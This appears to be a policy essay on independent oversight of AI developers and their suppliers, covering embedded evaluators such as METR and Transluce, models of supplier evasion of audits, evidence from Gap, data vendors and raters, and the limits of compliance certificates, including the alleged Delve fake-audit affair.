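The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously restricts Transluce, because developers find out what a model can do before they release it. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will at least see it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That assessment seems fair. Transluce also has the right to list what OpenAI refused to show it, which is valuable because factory audit reports rarely reach the public.

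METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up gives an early idea of what an assessor on site can do. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and analyzed internal data. They took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the work. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

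A committee of the British Parliament asked about those redactions. In its reply of December 4 (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A second team could repeat the auditor's reading in Gujarat, but here outsiders can't see much of the data. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

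Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, and it undermines Anthropic's comparison with examiners stationed inside banks, because a bank can't send its examiners away. The social ties are also a concern, and embedding will probably create more of them. Short and colleagues' finding on returning auditors suggests that familiarity could make assessors more lenient. However, METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports and disclosed how much evidence the company removed, which a captured assessor would probably have avoided.

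Rotating auditors would limit their familiarity with the client, but Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn the client's business. An AI developer's business surely takes a long time to learn. One compromise would be to keep the same team but have a second group repeat a random part of its work. None of these arrangements is known to include such a check.

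Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing embedded evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with a leading developer, much like an auditor that hopes to sell its client other services.

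### Whether the assessors reach the suppliers

None of the published terms extends to the developers' suppliers. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Apollo Research will examine training, testing and internal use. Accenture's work covers models and their safeguards. No assessor is known to have the right to enter a data vendor's office, interview its raters or test a machine at an evaluation vendor.

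METR comes closest, because it can publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic and its separate investigation of the 2026 break-ins concerns a fault at Irregular. But the access Anthropic has described for that investigation covers only Anthropic's employees and transcripts. METR may learn from them what Anthropic told Irregular about isolating the test machines, though it would need Irregular's cooperation to find out who there received the message and what they did with it.

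A developer could give an outside assessor access to its suppliers without a new law. OpenAI's contracts already allow it to audit a supplier's records and facilities, and it could ask an assessor to do this on its behalf. Under an arrangement closer to the Gujarat reform, several developers that share a supplier would pay into a common fund. An independent body would choose the assessor at random, and a second assessor would repeat a fifth of the checks without warning. The supplier would then have no influence over the choice of assessor, and no single developer could quietly ask for a milder report.

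Repeat checks and random assignment would both be harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. An evaluation vendor changes its settings between tests, so two honest assessors testing ten days apart could reach different results. The second assessor would have to examine logs from the same run or test the machine within minutes. Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, while only a handful of organizations can assess frontier AI, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

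## When a supplier complies, ignores the rule or fakes compliance

A good auditor can tell a buyer what a supplier does, but the supplier still decides whether to follow the rule. Following it usually costs money. The supplier can pay to comply, ignore the rule and hope nobody checks, or ignore it and spend something on deceiving anyone who does check. Transparentem found evidence of deception at most worksites in the investigations it has disclosed since 2019.

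### A small model of the choice

Complying costs the supplier c. If the buyer catches it breaking the rule, the supplier loses L, mainly in lost orders. The buyer catches an open violation with probability d0, so ignoring the rule openly costs d0 × L on average. A supplier that hides the violation pays h to falsify records and coach workers, which lowers the probability of being caught to d1, so hiding costs h + d1 × L on average. A supplier that cares only about money picks whichever of complying, ignoring or hiding costs least.

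Suppose a developer requires a data vendor to have a second person review every rating. The reviews cost the vendor $100,000 a year, and losing the developer's business would cost it $300,000 a year. Faking the reviews costs $20,000 and carries a 15 percent chance of being caught, for an expected cost of $20,000 + 0.15 × $300,000 = $65,000. If the developer rarely checks, and d0, the chance of catching a vendor that ignores the rule, is 0.2, then ignoring the rule has an expected cost of only $60,000, so the vendor ignores it. Suppose the developer then audits more often, which raises d0 to 0.5. Ignoring the rule now has an expected cost of $150,000, while faking still has one of $65,000. The extra auditing therefore leads the vendor to fake the reviews, and the developer's files look better than before.

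Auditing even more often would not by itself make the vendor comply. If the developer were certain to catch an open violation, hiding the violation would still cost the vendor 65, while complying would cost 100.

| Situation | Comply | Ignore | Hide | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare checks (d0 = 0.2) | 100 | 60 | 65 | Ignore |
| Frequent checks (d0 = 0.5) | 100 | 150 | 65 | Hide |
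| Frequent checks, and the loss doubles to 600 | 100 | 300 | 110 | Comply |
| Frequent checks, and faking costs 60 | 100 | 150 | 105 | Comply |
| Frequent checks, and auditors see through 30 percent of fakes | 100 | 150 | 110 | Comply |
| Frequent checks, and the buyer pays 40 of the cost | 60 | 150 | 65 | Comply |

With frequent checks, the loss has to exceed about 533 before complying becomes the vendor's cheapest option. Raising the loss too little can make things worse. If the developer checks rarely and raises it only from 300 to 450, ignoring the rule costs the vendor 90 and hiding the violation costs 87.5, so a vendor that used to break the rule openly now hides the violation.

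The example assumes that extra audits leave d1 unchanged. That is reasonable if the buyer only repeats a type of visit that the supplier already knows how to pass without complying. Interviews away from the workplace, or records that the developer keeps itself, would raise d1 and are worth more in this model than another announced visit.

The model also applies only to suppliers that know the rule. If nobody at Irregular knew that a customer wanted a test sealed, nobody there chose to break the rule, and a larger penalty would have made no difference. The model leaves out suppliers that would follow a rule at a loss because they think it is right.

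### How auditing can reduce care

Plambeck and Taylor (2016), of Stanford and Berkeley, published a fuller model in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*. In it, the supplier can combine options. It decides how much effort to put into care, which prevents harm such as a factory fire, and how much to put into hiding. The buyer decides how hard to audit.

A supplier loses its order after an audit only if the factory is unsafe, the auditor looks hard enough and the hiding fails. Apart from any accident costs the supplier would bear itself, its reward for taking more care therefore depends on the product of the auditing effort, the chance that hiding fails and the profit on the order. But more auditing also gives the supplier a reason to hide more, which lowers the chance that hiding fails. Suppose auditing effort rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the supplier responds by cutting that chance from 50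 to 25 percent. The product of the two falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the supplier takes less care.

Plambeck and Taylor call the circumstances in which this happens the backfiring condition. Whether it holds depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises as the supplier does more of it, but it always holds when the supplier's hiding is likely to succeed. A supplier whose hiding works 90 percent of the time can halve its chance of being exposed by raising that rate just five points, to 95 percent.

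Under this condition, publicizing bad audit reports and lending the supplier money can also make the supplier hide more and take less care. The most surprising result is that the supplier takes more care when the buyer pays less, because the order is worth less to it and it has less reason to hide. Most writers on supply chains would expect the opposite.

Penalties can backfire in the model too, sometimes because of how the buyer reacts. In one numerical example, a supplier that causes harm has to compensate the buyer. Because the buyer then has less to lose, it cuts its auditing effort from 0.62 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The supplier's care falls from 0.36 to 0.28, and its expected profit goes up.

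In the working-paper version, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) add that a buyer might get more compliance by committing in advance to audit little. They also warn that making auditors harder to deceive can be counterproductive. This conflicts with the small model above because that model has only one level of hiding, at a fixed cost, whereas their supplier can respond to better checks by putting more effort into faking compliance. Taylor was more optimistic when discussing an early version of the work. According to Newswise, he proposed making hiding more costly, through penalties and worker hotlines, and making compliance cheaper, for instance by helping suppliers schedule production.

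No one knows how often the backfiring condition holds. Plambeck and Taylor believe it is common or becoming so, but they offer only anecdotal evidence. Better evidence would be hard to get because the condition involves suppliers successfully hiding noncompliance, which leaves no trace in audit records. The model is a good reason to ask how a supplier will respond to an audit, but not to stop auditing or pay suppliers less.

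### Penalties at Gap

The American clothing company Gap changed its policy on penalties in 2016, which allowed a rare test of their effects. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) followed 1,366 of Gap's supplier factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

Auditors, mostly Gap's own, visited each factory about once a year for a day or two. After the visit, a computer turned the violations into a score, and factories below a fixed mark failed. Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories that had just failed with factories that had just passed, a method called regression discontinuity. A factory one point under the mark is probably much like a factory one point over it, so if their next audits differ, the failing grade is the likely cause. The comparison would be unreliable if factories could aim for a bare pass. That would have been difficult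 with more than 700 possible violations, each worth a set number of points, and the scores did not bunch just above the mark.

Until mid-2016, Gap took a cooperative approach to factories that failed audits. It monitored them more closely and gave them more help with their corrective plans, but they were about as likely to keep its business as factories that passed. From mid-2016, Gap gave failing factories the same help, but its purchasing managers also told them to pass future audits or risk losing their orders. The managers usually gave them one more chance.

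| | Cooperation only, 2010–2014 | Help and threats, 2016–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of failing on the next score | –1.2 points (95% interval –4.0 to 1.6) | +11.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 20.4) |
| Factories supplying Gap for longer than the median | No clear effect | +21 to +28 points |
| Newer suppliers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The 11.6 points amount to 0.8 standard deviations, and a failing grade made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. Results for 2015 and early 2016, when Gap had changed its scoring but not yet made threats, also show no effect, though they are less precise.

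The small model explains this fairly well. Under the old policy L was close to zero, so ignoring the rules cost almost nothing, and help that lowered c could not make compliance cheaper than ignoring them. L became large once the purchasing department intervened. Help may still be useful, because factories that passed with some violations also got corrective plans, and the study therefore measures only the effect of the additional attention that came with failing. Help may also have allowed the threatened factories to improve.

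Factories under threat might only have learned to hide violations better. Amengual and Distelhorst checked this with audits by Better Work, a program of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Better Work's visits are unannounced, and its auditors generally don't know the details of buyers' rating systems. These audits showed the same pattern, with no effect before the threats and an improvement of 26 to 30 points afterward. The estimates rest on only 26 to 40 audits and are very imprecise, and factories can deceive auditors on surprise visits too. Even so, better hiding probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

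The results are evidence against the idea that penalties generally backfire, at least for the violations that Gap's auditors usually record. Many of these are physical. In the study, exit route problems appear in 43 percent of audits, protective equipment problems in 36 percent and excessive overtime in 15 percent. A missing machine guard would be harder to hide than extra hours, so the threat of a penalty might produce more real improvement in safety equipment than in working time.

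Gap is also an unusually important customer. It often buys more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. Amengual and Distelhorst cite an average relationship of two years in Bangladesh's clothing industry. A small buyer that makes the same threat puts much less of a factory's business at risk. The threat did not bring factories into full compliance. Those that failed an audit averaged about 22 violations and still had 16 at the next one, though the most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Amengual and Distelhorst expect suppliers to stop improving once they are safely above the pass mark.

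### Whether buyers reward compliance

Buyers could also reward compliance with more orders or a higher price. In *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), Distelhorst and Locke used records from a company that places factory orders for hundreds of importers, mostly Western retailers. This sourcing agent graded factories from A to D and counted A and B as compliant.

In 2012, compliant factories received 64 percent more in orders than noncompliant ones. Most of that gap had other causes, since compliant factories were also larger, more punctual and better at passing quality inspections. Distelhorst and Locke followed 2,447 factories from 2009 to 2012 and compared each with itself over time. Becoming compliant was associated with only a 4 percent increase in orders (95 percent interval, 1 to 7 percent). The increase was clear only in clothing, which activists had targeted for decades. In toys, furniture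 and cookware, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

A 4 percent increase in sales is worth more to a factory if it comes from higher prices than if it comes from higher volume. A factory that sells $1 million of clothes at a profit of 2 percent earns $20,000. If it sells 4 percent more clothes at the same margin, it earns an extra $800, out of which it has to pay for compliance. If it sells the same amount at a 4 percent higher price, it earns an extra $40,000. The agent's data don't separate price from quantity. Distelhorst and Locke cite estimates that paying a living wage in China and Vietnam would raise the price of clothes by 2 to 12 percent, so even a 4 percent price increase would cover only the lower end of that range. Most factories in the study remained noncompliant.

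Evidence from one buyer is less encouraging. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, studied a North American sports brand they call Active, which had about 70 suppliers and a good reputation on labor standards. Active did not increase its orders when factories improved. When a factory moved from the better half of the violation counts to the worse half, Active's orders from it were about $243,000 higher the next season (95 percent interval $21,000 to $465,000). That is more than half of the roughly $400,000 in orders the average factory received each season. Lower prices and better delivery did not explain the increase.

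One of Active's largest clothing suppliers cut its violations from 13 to none by mid-2014 and received its smallest seasonal order of the period. In October, auditors found 12 new violations, along with false time records. The records showed nobody at work on Sundays, but the factory's own quality reports showed workers inspecting clothes on those days. Active's compliance staff pressed the factory hard to change, but Active placed $2.3 million in orders over the next three months. It later dropped the factory for poor quality and late deliveries. By then, the factory had fixed nearly all the violations.

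A manager at that factory could reasonably have concluded that delivery dates mattered and time records did not. Active doesn't seem to have intended this. Its staff told the researchers that several departments had to agree on each order and that most products were each made at a single factory. Moving a product to another factory could take months of sampling. Many purchasing staff treated compliance as a yes-or-no matter that the compliance team had already settled. Active did drop bad factories more readily, and 10 of the 13 it stopped using were in the half with more violations. But it did little between persuading a factory and dropping it, a gap that Amengual and colleagues call the "missing middle."

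The two studies can both be right, because the average reward across hundreds of importers can be modest even if some buyers give none. Neither gives a supplier reason to expect that extra orders will cover the cost of an expensive safety requirement. A buyer that wants compliance would do better to include that cost in the price it pays.

### Prices and deadlines

Buyers' purchasing practices also affect the cost of compliance. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each need half an hour to sew a shirt. In a 60-hour week, they can make 12,000 shirts. If the buyer raises the order to 14,000 and keeps the deadline, the factory can run a 70-hour week, send some of the shirts elsewhere or deliver late. The buyer's code forbids the 70-hour week, its subcontracting rules may forbid sending shirts elsewhere, and the factory may lose the customer if it delivers late. Complying with the overtime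 limit is then about as expensive for the factory as being caught breaking it.

According to studies that Amengual and Distelhorst cite, Nike determined that its own purchasing practices had led to overtime violations in factories that it required to limit overtime. The labor researcher Mark Anner describes a "price squeeze" that leaves suppliers little room for any practice that raises their costs. Suppliers who see a buyer's purchasing practices contradict its labor rules may assume that the rules are a formality. Amengual and Distelhorst think that the threats at Gap worked partly because they came from the purchasing department, whose demands factories already took seriously.

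This seems to contradict Plambeck and Taylor, whose model implies that a lower price can make a supplier take more care. In their model, though, price matters mainly because it determines how much the supplier stands to lose in an audit. The model does not cover a factory that can no longer meet its deadline within legal hours. Caro and colleagues' data on hidden subcontracting give limited support to the usual view of low prices and none to the usual view of short deadlines. Price and time pressure probably matter most for rules that directly use up money or hours, such as overtime limits, and less for rules such as keeping an exit clear.

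### Data vendors and their largest customers

AI developers have a good deal of power over data vendors. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work, and that Amazon alone appears to use 18. A single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. The vendor Appen acknowledges that its large customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities." TELUS, another vendor, has warned that losing major contracts is a serious risk and that clients may push for lower prices.

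A vendor that depends on one customer has a large L, much like Gap's long-standing suppliers, so a developer's threat to leave should carry weight if what holds for clothing also holds for data work. But the threat works only if a vendor that behaves well can expect to keep the contract. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which brought in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour about a year before. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency. In 2025 Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of the company, reportedly to keep Google's plans and data from Meta. A month later Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told Silva there was "no evidence" that the investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

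Neither vendor is known to have lost the work over a broken rule. In the earlier example, a loss of 600 made compliance the cheapest choice. If the vendor thinks it has an even chance of losing the contract whatever it does, the expected loss from misconduct falls to 300, and hiding becomes cheapest again. Developers that often switch vendors may therefore weaken their own threats. This fits the Gap results, in which threats had no clear effect on newer suppliers.

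Vendors also learn which rules matter from what a buyer screens for. Amazon's cloud marketplace, where customers can hire data vendors, screens them for cybersecurity, technical controls and signed confidentiality agreements. Silva found no indication that it screens for working conditions. A vendor could reasonably conclude that it might lose business over poor security but would not over poor treatment of raters.

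Raters face a similar choice. Suppose the freelance nurse from the invented chain in Manila earns $1 per rating and needs four minutes to check a medical answer properly. She makes $15 an hour if she is careful and $30 if she skims each answer in two minutes. If the vendor catches a tenth of the skimmed ratings and refuses to pay for them, she still makes $27. The vendor would have to catch far more of them, or suspend her account, to make careful work worthwhile. But if the vendor limits her to two minutes per answer, she can't follow the instructions at all, and stricter checks would only punish her for the vendor's decision. A developer that demands careful ratings but pays for only two minutes each would repeat Nike's mistake with overtime.

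Raters may also be reluctant to say they have too little time. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. A developer therefore can't assume that a time limit is workable just because it hears no complaints.

Silva links low prices, tight deadlines and abrupt contract changes to worse pay, less stability and lost jobs. She does not show that these pressures lead to worse labels or less reliable safety tests, and Runyon's argument about stress has no measurements to support it. The closest link to a safety failure is at Irregular, whose chief executive cited time pressure in explaining the unsealed test machines. He had an interest in placing some of the responsibility on his customers' schedules.

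A developer could measure how time pressure affects ratings by giving the same set of medical answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters. One group would have two minutes per answer and the other four, and the developer would compare both groups' ratings with the judgments of specialists who had no time limit. If the two-minute group missed more dangerous answers, the developer would know how much safety it was losing by paying for two fewer minutes per answer.

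## What a certificate says about actual practice

A developer that doesn't want to run its own experiment can ask the vendor for a certificate. This costs the developer little, and one inspection can serve all the vendor's customers. But someone else decided what the inspector would check, and the developer may see only that the vendor passed.

### How a supplier gets a certificate

Suppose the outsourcing company in the invented Manila chain wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard but don't certify anyone. The company first decides which activities and sites the certificate will cover, known as its scope. It then sets up a management system by writing policies, assessing its risks, making someone responsible for each risk,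 and having senior managers review how well the system works.

Next, the company hires a certifier, a private firm such as SGS. The certifier reads the company's documents and then visits to see whether people follow them, interviewing some staff and looking at a sample of records. The company has to correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a shorter surveillance visit each year and a fuller one before the certificate expires.

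National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certifiers by reviewing their procedures and sitting in on some of their audits. An accredited certifier can't certify a system it has just helped to design. But suppliers choose and pay their certifiers, so the certifiers have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had before the trial. Some certifiers have no accreditation at all, and a buyer who doesn't look for the accreditation mark may not notice.

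Buyers can also overlook a certificate's scope. The Manila company could certify only its office and leave out the nurses who work from home. The certificate would be valid, but nobody would have checked how those nurses handle the developer's material.

Companies often advertise a SOC 2 report as a certificate too, but it works differently. The supplier describes its system and the controls it uses to meet criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and an accounting firm tests those controls.

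| | ISO certificate | SOC 2 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who issues it | A certifier, ideally an accredited one | A licensed accounting firm |
| What the buyer gets | A page or two naming the standard and the scope | A long report with the auditor's opinion and, in Type 2, each test and its result |
| Period | Usually three years, with yearly visits | A single date (Type 1) or a past period of months (Type 2) |
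| Who oversees the issuer | An accreditation body | The accounting profession and state licensing boards |

A Type 2 report gives a buyer much more information than an ISO certificate, but this helps only if somebody at the developer reads it. If 4 of 25 departing workers kept their access for weeks, the report should list that as an exception even when the overall opinion is favorable, whereas the certificate would not mention it.

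### What the AI standard covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, extends the management-system approach to AI. It requires an organization that develops, sells or uses AI to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, assign responsibilities, and keep checking that these arrangements work. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, and the organization must justify leaving any of them out. One control requires it to make sure that what its suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible AI.

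The certificate covers the organization's process for managing AI and does not establish that any model is safe. At an evaluation vendor, a certifier might find that managers had listed an open internet connection as a risk, told an engineer to check for it and kept records of the checks. The certifier would not have to test the connection. A certified organization may also accept a serious risk if it follows its own process for making that decision.

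ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for certifying management systems by setting requirements for certifiers that audit organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers must use people who understand the standard, AI and AI's risks, and must allow enough time for the organization's size and AI work. This should rule out an auditor who knows only office security. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require auditors to test models. Certifiers issued the earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before these rules existed.

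### How much a buyer can infer

Suppose a developer is considering 200 suppliers, of which 100 are safe, meaning they follow its safety requirements. Ninety-five of the safe suppliers have a certificate. How useful the certificate is to the developer then depends on how many unsafe suppliers also have one. If 90 of them do, 95 of the 185 certified suppliers are safe, or 51 percent, which is barely higher than the 50 percent among all 200. If only 40 of them do, 95 of the 135 certified suppliers are safe, or 70 percent.

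| Unsafe suppliers with a certificate | Chance that a certified supplier is safe | Chance that an uncertified supplier is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the odds after seeing the certificate:

odds of safe after = odds of safe before × (share of safe suppliers certified ÷ share of unsafe suppliers certified)

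The odds here start at 1 to 1. In the first row the certificate multiplies them by 95/90, or about 1.06, and in the second by 95/40, or about 2.4. The numbers are invented because nobody knows the real shares for AI suppliers.

In the first two rows, the developer learns more from a missing certificate than from a certificate. This is true only if nearly all safe suppliers are certified, which is doubtful in a trade with many young companies. If only half of the safe suppliers and 40 percent of the unsafe ones are certified, an uncertified supplier has a 45 percent chance of being safe. A developer that turned away every small firm without a certificate would lose many good suppliers.

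A certificate helps a buyer choose between suppliers if certified suppliers are safer on average, whether they were already safer (a selection effect) or became safer through the work of getting certified. The difference matters once the buyer makes certification compulsory. If certificates only identify suppliers that were already safe, forcing the rest to get one improves nobody's practice. The certificate also stops distinguishing safe suppliers from unsafe ones, because both now have it, and the buyer moves from the second row of the table to the first. OpenAI's demand for a yearly independent security review therefore makes most sense if the review improves security.

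### Certificates and workplace accidents

The best evidence on whether safer firms seek certification, and whether certification makes them safer, comes from workplace safety, because governments count injuries. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

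They found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a certifier's summary of an earlier version, adds that each extra case was associated with a 21 percent lower probability of adopting a certified system in the next two years.

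Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of certification by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their injuries changed. Suppose injuries fall from 10 a year to 6 at a certified factory and from 10 to 7.5 at its uncertified match. The certified factory would presumably have improved to 7.5 anyway, so only the further drop to 6, a 20 percent reduction, is attributed to certification. The study's average estimate was also 20 percent, and it was 24 percent for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties. The method accounts for trends that affect both groups, but if a new manager who cared about safety brought in both the certificate and better machines, the effect of the machines would be wrongly attributed to certification.

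Bureau Veritas wrote that the study "eliminates all doubt" about certification. BSI said the case was conclusively proved and put the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300. Both companies sell certificates, and a larger Danish study has since reached a different result.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces in Denmark with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. Two years before certification, the certified workplaces already had a 14 percent lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15 percent lower, almost the same difference. If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20 percent, the difference would have grown to about 31 percent, which is outside the study's margin of error of 3 to 25 percent. The rate of all reportable accidents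 also did not improve relative to the uncertified workplaces.

The certified Danish workplaces may have made their improvements while preparing for the audit, more than two years ahead. If so, certification did have an effect, but the study counted it as selection. Certification may also add more in the United States, because Danish law already requires every employer to assess workplace risks in writing, while US federal law has no such general duty. On balance, the two studies give a buyer fairly good reason to prefer a certified workplace and weaker reason to think that requiring a certificate will prevent accidents.

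### Certificates for show

Certified organizations can do more for safety on average even if a minority certify only for appearances. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces about what they did for safety. Certified workplaces generally did more than uncertified ones, both in procedures, such as systematic planning, and in specific measures to prevent harm. But one small group of certified workplaces did considerably less than uncertified workplaces, and another had plenty of procedures but few preventive measures. The second group closely fits the description of decoupling, because procedures are the part of a safety program that auditors can see most easily.

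*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research on ISO 9001, the quality standard, and ISO 14001, the environmental one. Much of that research concludes that companies adopt these standards mainly to look respectable to outsiders, and that some change little in how they operate. Companies under suspicion have the most to gain from looking respectable, and in one study it cites, of 3,152 North American car-parts suppliers, those that had to report toxic releases were more likely to get ISO 14001 certificates. But a company that handles toxic substances also has more use for an environmental management system, so these certificates may still have reflected actual practice.

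Other studies in the same review are more favorable. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, although that standard concerns product quality. Writing down how a job should be done may have led managers to notice that it was dangerous.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also compared accident rates at 5,147 Spanish companies, using interviews with managers. Certified companies reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones 62, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For fatal accidents, certified companies had a significantly higher rate, 0.59 compared with 0.05, probably because certificates are most common in dangerous industries. These overall rates don't show whether a certified building firm is safer than an uncertified one, which is what a buyer would want to know.

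Some certificates attract the wrong applicants. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He judged trustworthiness by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests, downloading files to check for spyware and submitting new email addresses to check for spam. Dubious sites may gain a good deal from a seal that well-known shops don't need, so easy certification attracts dubious sites. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern.

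TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to get certified and that every successful one had to make changes first. Neither figure refutes Edelman, because a program that attracts bad applicants can turn away 12 percent and still certify many bad ones. TRUSTe's better point was that its standard concerned informed choice about personal data. A site could meet that standard and still distribute spyware, so Edelman was partly measuring something TRUSTe had never promised to check. But few visitors who saw the word "trust" would have drawn that distinction.

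The seal was a bad sign only in relative terms. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* classed 5.4 percent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, so nearly 95 percent were fine. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution about his choice of measure.

### Quality certificates in Indian software

India's software exporters resemble AI suppliers more than a building firm does. In the 1990s their clients were far away and had little way to judge a vendor's quality. Many American and European companies considered bids only from vendors certified under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which rates how well an organization controls its software work, from chaotic at Level 1 to continuously improving at Level 5.

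Gao and Gopal (2007), in *To CMM or Not to CMM?*, followed 66 Indian vendors that together accounted for about 65 percent of India's IT services exports from 1997 to 2002. About two-thirds of them got a certificate at Level 3 or above during those years. Vendors were more likely to get one if they had lower costs and larger exports, or if their direct competitors already had one.

Exports then rose, mainly in the first year after certification. Gao and Gopal also found a small fall in operating costs, but it disappeared when they allowed for unobserved differences between vendors that chose certification and those that didn't. That check used only 38 vendors, so it could have missed a modest saving. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, a later article on the same industry and years, also found higher exports and no change in costs. Both works interpret the certificate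 more as a signal to clients than as a source of efficiency.

Neither work shows that the clients were right to trust the signal. Gao and Gopal had no separate measure of software quality and used certification as a stand-in for it. Earlier studies they cite found better quality and productivity in individual projects that followed the model's practices. This suggests that the practices work, but a buyer still needs to know whether a certified vendor uses them on the buyer's project. Even offices of the same company sometimes had different levels of certification.

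*Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* (Gao, Gopal and Agarwal, 2010) found that a certificate raised a vendor's exports more when few of its competitors had one. Clients seem to have given a certificate less weight as more vendors obtained it, roughly as the Bayes example would predict. If all data vendors acquire ISO/IEC 42001, a developer should likewise expect the certificate to be less useful for telling them apart.

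A certificate is a useful signal when good suppliers can get it cheaply and bad ones can't. An earlier study of American and other organizations put the median cost of moving up the CMM levels at $1,375 per engineer. At that rate, an exporter with 1,450 engineers would have spent about $2 million. Bad suppliers might well have decided against spending so much, but they have no such reason to hold back if they can buy the documents without doing the work.

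### The Delve affair

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who describes working for one of Delve's customers, accused the company of selling fake compliance. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), says in *Delve* that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed hundreds of customers' audit reports in December 2025. Several customers then exchanged information.

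DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened and records of security exercises that nobody carried out. Customers only had to click to accept them. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance. According to the post, more than 99 percent of customers over the preceding six months went through one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which signed the reports without checking them properly. If this is true, it goes far beyond leniency toward a paying client, because SOC 2 rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

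The post also reflects badly on Delve's customers. DeepDelver's employer knew that the standard policies described security measures it didn't have, but adopted them because it lacked the time to rewrite them. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. Delve also provided a web page where the employer's own customers could read that the penetration test had taken place, but DeepDelver says it never did.

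IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. The auditors' conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports matched word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

Identical wording and shared errors in the reports can't show whether an auditor tested anything before signing. Auditors' opinions follow a set form, and if two firms produced nearly all the reports, each would naturally have reused its own template. The shared errors do suggest that the text had a common source and that nobody read it closely. The allegation that somebody wrote conclusions before the observation periods had ended is much more serious, because an auditor can't know in March whether a control will keep working until June. Matching wording can't settle that allegation,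 but dated drafts could.

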